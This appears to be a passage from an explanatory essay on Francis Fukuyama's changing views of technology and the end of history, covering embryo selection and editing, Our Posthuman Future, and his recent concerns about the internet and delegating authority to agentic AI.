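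Companies want to go further. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she planned to develop gene-edited babies openly. Her company closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and she started another, Origin Genomics (Undark, 2026). The new company is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes, according to Stein (2026). A rival, Preventive, also says it wants to prevent severe disease and has looked for sites abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates.

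It has a reason to look abroad, because American regulations prohibit editing embryos that could become babies, and the Food and Drug Administration cannot review trials of the procedure. The Washington Post's *DNA editing of human embryos reignites debate over designer babies* adds that federal money cannot support research that creates or destroys human embryos. British and Australian law also rule out reproductive use, according to Monash University's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development*. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) oppose heritable editing for at least the next ten years because they see no medical need for it, no proof of safety and no settled ethics or governance. So far, both the law and the companies' stated aims stay within the limits Wilson expected.

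### What choosing among embryos can do

Embryo selection has advanced faster than gene editing. A couple undergoing IVF can have a laboratory compute each embryo's polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait, and then choose the embryo with the best score. Visscher and colleagues identify a girl called Aurea as the first child born after this kind of selection.

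The gains are small because the embryos are siblings. Suppose a score accounts for a share *R²* of the variation in a trait across the population. Only about half of that variation occurs within a family, so the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is roughly

$$G = e_n\,\sigma\sqrt{R^2/2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the trait and *eₙ* is the expected lead, in standard deviations, of the best of *n* random draws over the average. For ten embryos *eₙ* is about 1.54. The essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the highest *R²* attainable for IQ at 14%, using a large study of siblings. With σ at 15 points, the gain is about 6 points. The score then available accounted for only 4.9%, which gives between 3 and 4 points. People who take an IQ test twice within thirty days differ by 8 points on average.

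The predicted gain from embryo selection grows slowly as the number of embryos increases. Choosing the best of ten for educational attainment gives a predicted gain of about ten months of schooling, but another ten months would take about a thousand embryos. Karavani et al. (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, estimated average gains of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height with the technology of the time. In the large families they examined, the child with the highest polygenic score for height was usually not the tallest.

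Selection looks even weaker for Fukuyama's own example, breeding less violent people. The same essay cites a finding that common genetic variants account for an average of only 6% of the variation in childhood behaviour. By the formula above, choosing among ten embryos would shift such a trait by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Nucleus Genomics, an American company, still offers predictions of embryos' height, body mass index and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, the highest is about 7 points above the average, which is closer to the critics' upper bound than 14.3 suggests. The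 figure is still a prediction, and no one has shown that the children benefit.

*Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review from May 2026, notes that fertility clinics do not offer this screening as standard care and that professional societies think it is not ready. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, reports that scientists are divided over it. Even for disease, the differences between embryos can be small. In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a September 2026 study of breast cancer scores, the embryo with the best score and the one standard grading would favour typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking.

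### What editing many genes could do

Editing avoids the main limit on selection because it can introduce variants that neither parent carries. Visscher and colleagues calculated what would happen if embryologists could change the ten known variants with the largest effect on each of several diseases.

| Disease | Lifetime risk, unedited | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
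| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

They also predicted that five edits could lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations, far outside the normal range. These theoretical results assume that the listed variants cause the diseases, but geneticists know very few of the genetic causes of common diseases with certainty. For coronary disease, being wrong about just the two most important variants would cut the predicted reduction in risk from 32-fold to less than tenfold. No one can yet safely make so many precise edits in an embryo. Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of variants might become possible in about thirty years, which would still be within the few generations Fukuyama had in mind.

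Their paper largely supports Wilson on side effects. "Pleiotropy is the norm in genetics," they write, and a variant that protects against one disease can raise the risk of another. They worry less about epistasis, since most human genetic variation appears to be additive, though rare combinations could still cause harm. But they also think editing could conceivably one day produce large changes in traits such as intelligence, and that people with radically different psychologies might develop very different values. The hazards Wilson raises therefore make Fukuyama's forecast harder to fulfil, but not impossible.

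A bigger obstacle is that embryo editing requires IVF, so it can't reach children conceived naturally. If 1% of people had their cholesterol lowered by five standard deviations, the population average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations. As long as most parents conceive naturally, editing is more likely to create an unusual minority than a new human nature. Fukuyama told Walker that he thought the more likely danger was elites separating themselves genetically from everyone else.

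Public opinion supports Wilson less than the law does. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey of 6,800 Americans in which about 40% considered heritable editing, for medical and other traits, either morally acceptable or not a moral issue, and only 17% thought it wrong. Respondents in most countries in another survey strongly opposed editing for intelligence, but in India 64% were in favour. If a few countries permitted it, others might feel pressure to follow for fear of falling behind, which is roughly what Fukuyama's 1992 argument about rivalry between states would imply.

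## From the essay to Our Posthuman Future and to artificial intelligence

By 2002 Fukuyama no longer thought that rivalry between states made technology impossible to control. In *Our Posthuman Future* he kept the forecast of the 1999 essay and added a theory of rights and a plan for regulating biotechnology. *Prospect*'s review called the book an attempt to make amends for the earlier thesis.

### The case for control

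Fukuyama begins *Our Posthuman Future* with two novels. In *1984*, George Orwell imagined the telescreen, a wall-sized device through which the state watches every household. Fukuyama thinks Orwell foresaw the technology well but got its politics wrong, since the personal computer let citizens watch their governments instead. He finds the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* harder to object to, because its citizens are healthy and contented. The state has bred them into castes and abolished the family, and hardly anyone misses what they have lost. Fukuyama objects that they have stopped being human, and he spends much of the book explaining why that would be bad.

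The same contrast explains which technologies worry him. Nuclear weapons alarmed people from the start, so governments controlled them strictly. In the opening chapter he is equally calm about nanotechnology, the self-replicating molecular machines that the computer scientist Bill Joy feared might destroy their makers. He calls such threats "the easiest to deal with because they are so obvious". He considers biotechnology harder because it "mixes obvious benefits with subtle harms in one seamless package".

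Fukuyama sketches how this might happen within a generation or two. In his scenarios, drug companies tailor drugs to each patient's genes, and people use them to choose one personality for Wednesday and another for the weekend. Doctors regrow worn-out organs, so people live well past 100, but their opinions harden and they refuse to make way for their great-grandchildren. Rich parents screen their embryos until anyone can guess a young person's background from looks and intelligence. The harm comes from the combined effect of choices that each person had good reason to make, not from a tyrant.

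In 1992 Fukuyama had argued that nobody could freeze technology. He now replied that governments already restrict a good deal of it, including biological weapons and experiments on people who have not consented. Some people break these rules, but he argued that this is no more a reason to abandon them than unpunished murders are a reason to legalise murder. In his Carnegie talk he said that nobody can or should stop the growth of scientific knowledge, but that governments can steer its application. This distinction reconciles most of his new position with the earlier book.

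That distinction also changes the 1999 argument. If steering works, science can continue indefinitely without producing a posthuman future, and the outcome depends on politics. Rivalry between countries is still the weak point. In a passage reproduced in Walker's notes, Fukuyama named Asia as the region most likely to opt out of an international consensus, because countries such as Singapore and South Korea had both the laboratories and the commercial incentive. Rules on consent slow a country's research a little, but forgoing a reliable way to make children cleverer could set it back much more, so the success of existing rules is an imperfect guide to whether the ones he wanted would work.

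### From human nature to rights

"Second Thoughts" used human nature to explain why liberal democracy had won, and Our Posthuman Future also uses it to justify human rights. Fukuyama defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that arise from genes rather than environment. He bases rights on it after setting aside two other possible sources. He sets aside God because people cannot reach political agreement about religion, and he sets aside law and custom because they differ from place to place, so rights based on them alone could not be universal.

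Fukuyama calls his approach Aristotelian. He holds that we have to know what human beings naturally want and can do in order to know what is good for them. He gave Christianity Today the example of our ability to reason and learn. In his view, a life that lets this ability grow is better than one that stunts it, and rights protect the better life.

Fukuyama illustrates the political side with a letter Thomas Jefferson wrote near the end of his life, which said that most people had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few booted and spurred to ride them. Fukuyama reads this as a statement of fact on which political equality rests. White men with property once denied rights to women and Black Americans because they believed these groups lacked the necessary intelligence or character. That belief was false, which helped extend rights to everyone. Genetic engineering could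 make a belief of that kind true. The essay's danger was that liberal democracy might stop suiting human beings. This adds a second danger, that there might no longer be a single group of human beings to whom equal rights apply.

The standard objection is that facts about nature do not yield duties. People favour their relatives, for instance, but that does not show that officials should. Nature also contains much cruelty. Fukuyama answers the first point with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's argument that ideas such as wanting, needing, happiness and health connect facts with duties. If a man needs water to live and wants to live, he has a reason to drink. Fukuyama responds to the point about cruelty by conceding that human nature does not translate simply into rights. He says people have to use philosophy, which he describes as rational discussion, to decide which of their natural ends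 matter most.

Fukuyama's appeal to philosophy weakens his appeal to human nature. People naturally want to dominate others as well as to be treated as equals, and Fukuyama had emphasized both desires in 1992. If philosophy is needed to choose between them, then the standard comes from philosophy rather than from human nature, which provides only the options.

His answer is also limited because it ties duties to what people want, so if engineers changed what people want, the duties would change too. This supports his claim that altering human nature would alter rights, but does not show that the alteration would be wrong. Walker asked him in 2025 whether it would be less bad to upgrade every person at once in the same way. Fukuyama did not say yes or no, but spoke of unanticipated consequences and asked what people would want to change in the first place. Those are good reasons for caution,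 but they would be much weaker if the change were equal and well understood.

### Factor X

Fukuyama argues that if all people deserve equal respect, they must share something that remains once we ignore race, sex, culture, wealth and talent. He calls this basis of human dignity Factor X. Others have identified it with reason, language, moral choice or consciousness, but for Fukuyama it is "all of these qualities coming together in a human whole", and every member of the species has the genetic endowment to become such a whole. He gives special weight to the full range of human emotions, because they produce our purposes and therefore our values.

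Defining Factor X as a bundle of qualities has an advantage, because if dignity rested on reason alone, a cleverer person would seem to have more of it. But the definition doesn't show how much a change to one quality matters, so it would give little help to an official deciding whether a drug that dulls anger damages Factor X.

Walker asked whether Neanderthals would have had human rights, and Fukuyama said this was a real problem. He thought we might protect them from suffering but still deny them the vote if they could not make political choices, as we deny it to children. He also suspected that animals share many parts of Factor X that we had considered unique to human beings, noting that his dog dreams, gets angry and is pleased to see him.

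That is hard to reconcile with the 2002 book. There he credited Nietzsche with seeing that if there is a continuum between human and nonhuman, there is also one between higher and lower kinds of human being, and hierarchy returns. On his later account, the continuum between human and nonhuman already exists. Equality then depends less on an essence than on a lucky gap between us and the other apes, left by the extinction of the creatures that might have stood between. But this also makes his fear of genetic engineering easier to understand, because engineers could fill the gap.

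### The agency and the line it would have to draw

Fukuyama's policy slogan was "Hands off human nature." In practice he wanted to allow therapy, which heals the sick, and restrict enhancement, which improves the healthy. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Posthuman Future?* summarises the plan he set out in his winter 2002 article, "How to Regulate Science".

Fukuyama wanted a complete ban on cloning to produce children. He thought such cloning would create unnatural relations between parent and child and open the way to designer babies, and that a ban would prove governments could control such technology. He thought most other techniques needed finer rules, which would have to settle, for example, whether parents who could screen embryos for birth defects could also select for intelligence, skin colour or sexual orientation. He considered the Food and Drug Administration's mandate too narrow for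 such questions, and private money now paid for much of the research. So he proposed a new agency with legal authority over all research and development in the field, whoever funded it.

The agency would have trouble with Fukuyama's own favourite example, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In the Carnegie talk he explained that the disorder has no known pathogen. Doctors diagnose it in children at the far end of a normal range of ability to sit still. Ritalin plainly helps children at the extreme, but parents and teachers could often manage without it for those closer to the middle. There is no biological cut-off, so somebody has to choose one. The cholesterol edits that Visscher and colleagues modelled raise a similar difficulty, because they would prevent disease by taking people far outside the normal range.

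Longer life is a worse problem for the rule. Fukuyama calls it "individually rational and desirable but socially disastrous". He argues that people form their view of the world by about thirty and rarely change it, so politics and scholarship often move forward only when a generation dies. In Russia in 2002, he said, only people over sixty-five still voted Communist. Promotion in companies and hiring in universities also depend on older people leaving. Yet a cure for Alzheimer's disease or heart failure is therapy by any definition, so a regulator who applied the distinction faithfully would approve every step towards an outcome that Fukuyama considers disastrous.

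The legal scholar June Carbone, who reviewed the book for the *Michigan Law Review* in 2003, finds Fukuyama compelling on the dangers but less persuasive on how a liberal democracy should govern them. One reason to agree is that his agency would have to decide which human ends matter most, and liberal states usually leave citizens to disagree about that. He ruled out a religious foundation because people could not agree on it, but they do not agree on an Aristotelian one either. He was counting on coalitions like the one behind the cloning bill before Congress, which had united religious conservatives with environmentalists and some feminists, and he expected libertarians to be the main dissenters. Such a coalition can ban a single procedure that its members dislike for different reasons, but an agency would need reasons they share to settle the many cases that followed.

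### The afterword and the internet

Technology has a smaller place in the 2006 afterword. It had been the fundamental flaw in Fukuyama's argument in 1999, but now it was one of four challenges. BioEdge lists the others as Islam, global governance and failed states in the developing world. Fukuyama still expected biotechnology to bring "new approaches to social engineering", but he was writing about biology, not technology in general.

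Fukuyama was not as worried about computers in these years. In 2002 he wrote that information technology brought many benefits and relatively few harms, and so needed little regulation. By 2025 he had reversed that judgement. He told Walker that the internet had been "all too successful" at spreading information. Once anyone could publish, he said, no source had the authority to settle a question of fact, and he found it hard to imagine democracy working among people who share no facts.

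The example supports the broad reading of the 1999 essay, in which any technology can reopen History, because the internet did not change human nature. People wanted recognition as much in 2025 as they did in 1995. The internet instead weakened the agreement on basic facts that democracy needs. Voters can accept an election result while disagreeing about taxes, but not while disagreeing about who won.

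The broad reading already appears in the opening chapter of *Our Posthuman Future*, which gives two older examples. Agriculture produced large hierarchical societies and made slavery more practical than it had been among hunter-gatherers. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that cleaned raw cotton, made cotton profitable and revived slavery in the American South. Fukuyama wrote there that technology does not inherently favour freedom, and that the late twentieth century happened to produce what the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool called technologies of freedom. But he assumed that the internet would remain one of them. That mistake should lower confidence in his 2002 scheme, which depended on knowing in advance which technologies were safe to leave alone.

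### Delegating power to machines

Artificial intelligence appears in the 2002 book mainly as a test of Factor X. Fukuyama expected machines to come very close to human intelligence, but thought it very unlikely that they would acquire emotions. He rejected the Turing test, under which a machine that converses like a person counts as having a human mind, because it examines only outward behaviour. If he was wrong, he said, human beings would be only complicated machines, with serious consequences for dignity. He trusted people to protect themselves from machines that might kill them. "So far we've had a reasonable record in keeping our machines under control," he wrote, with Joy's nanotechnology in mind.

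Fukuyama still doubts that machines feel anything. He gave Walker an example from the writer Robert Wright. An engineer can build a robot that pulls its hand out of a flame without feeling pain, so behaviour cannot show whether a machine has feelings. His view of control has changed, however. When Walker asked what political order might follow the spread of AI, Fukuyama declined to predict one, but said that the big issue would be power. "I suspect we probably will," he said of whether people would let machines make life-and-death decisions about other human beings.

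In June 2025 Fukuyama published an essay on the subject in the online magazine Persuasion. He writes in its opening, reproduced in RealClearBooks' *Delegation and Destruction* (2025), that he has come to appreciate the dangers of AI better. Some are already here, such as faked videos that nobody can easily check, which aggravate the loss of shared facts. The essay's larger concern is agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. A reader at Persuasion quotes its description of the dilemma organisations face: "they need to delegate authority, but in doing so they risk losing control". In *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, a podcast episode based on the essay, Fukuyama expects people to give machines too much authority.

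The idea comes from Fukuyama's work on bureaucracy. In the 1990s he and a colleague studied army organisation for RAND and found that the US Army had borrowed a German doctrine under which generals set broad aims and junior officers decide how to achieve them, because a lieutenant attacking a village knows what is happening there. Toyota let every assembly worker stop the whole line for the same reason. In a 2013 article he added that the amount of authority delegated should match the capacity of the people who receive it, so economists at the Federal Reserve can have wide discretion, whereas airport security staff need simple rules.

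Applied to AI, that rule would give machines more authority as they become more capable, which undermines his own warning. To justify the warning, he needs another condition, such as the trust he mentions in passing as a requirement of Toyota's system. A general knows a good deal about what his lieutenants want and fear but much less about a machine, especially if, as Fukuyama says, behaviour does not reveal what is happening inside it.

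Jerry Kaplan, commenting on the essay at Persuasion, called its claim of an existential threat a wild exaggeration. He argued that AI systems do not want anything and are dangerous mainly as tools of malicious people, and that agentic AI was "pretty much nowhere yet". The last point is now out of date, since by late 2026 agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His point about wants is better, because human subordinates usually escape control when their interests differ from their employer's. But a subordinate who misunderstands an order can also do great damage, especially if he has a lot of authority.

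By the test Fukuyama set in 2002, AI now belongs with biotechnology and not with Joy's machines. Delegating to AI is useful at each step, and people lose control gradually, so no single moment alarms them into protecting themselves. His policy has changed accordingly, and in a September 2026 essay he favoured regulating AI and negotiating a slowdown. A negotiated slowdown at least addresses the rivalry he described in 1992, because a state that slows down alone may fall behind.

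Fukuyama does not expect a machine to design the successor to liberal democracy. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), he grants that AI has many answers but denies that it can build a new society by itself. He had given Walker his reasons. Political intelligence depends on context, so a policy that works in China may fail in India, or work in only some Indian states. Good leaders also draw on experience that a computer would find hard to extract and weigh. And if the machine recommended handing power to machines, those who hold power would refuse. He thinks political systems evolve by trial and error. If so, AI could change which systems survive, even if it could never work out the best one in advance.

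### Who connects AI with the end of history

The general principle that technology as a whole drives History is Fukuyama's own. The phrase "recommencement of history" is also his, but he used it in 2002 about biotechnology, while Walker applied it to artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as a person in every area.

Walker also suggested that AIs could be posthumans, our descendants by culture though not by blood. Asked whether a posthuman future would come from biology or from AI, Fukuyama said that it was hard to know and might involve both, through a gradual merger of computers and brains. When Walker asked what government would suit a society of AIs without thymos, Fukuyama replied that this was "never going to happen".

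When Walker suggested that machines might make human labour redundant and leave everyone on a basic income, Fukuyama rejected the premise on the grounds that human desires have no limit. He added that a basic income would fail in any case because people draw their dignity from being useful. This second argument applies the struggle for recognition, an idea from his 1992 book, to AI. A commenter on another essay at Persuasion suggested that if democracies control AI through centralised licensing and emergency executive decisions, history might end in the opposite direction, with authoritarian methods everywhere.

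### The memoir of 2026

In *In the Realm of the Last Man*, Fukuyama (2026) returns to recognition, thymos and human nature through an account of his own life. In a passage quoted in Reason, he still holds that liberal societies satisfy the demand for recognition by giving citizens equal rights. The book also discusses transhumanism, the use of technology to improve human beings, according to Reason.

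The technological fear that stands out in Fukuyama's interview with Prospect is more ordinary. He imagines a cascade of failures in a society whose members cannot read a paper map when the satellite signal drops, or repair the robotaxi that has replaced the family car. These people resemble last men, though their genes are unaltered, because they have let machines do things they once had to learn. Fukuyama builds his own computers, and he and Mounk discussed making things by hand as a remedy for dependence on large technology companies.

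Fukuyama's latest revision of the end of history barely involves technology. He told Prospect that it may prove to be "a sort of cyclical thing". People who have lived under a dictatorship value liberalism, but their grandchildren take it for granted, try something illiberal, learn how bad it is and return to liberalism. Human nature stays fixed throughout, and history continues because people get bored and forget, not because science changes them, as he argued in 1999. This is a rival explanation of the populism that he elsewhere blames partly on the internet, and he has not said how much weight each deserves. It also complicates his case against longer lives. In 2002 he wanted generations to pass so that societies could change their minds, but if Poland's young voters are a problem because they have no memory of dictatorship, a country full of very old people might be slower to forget.
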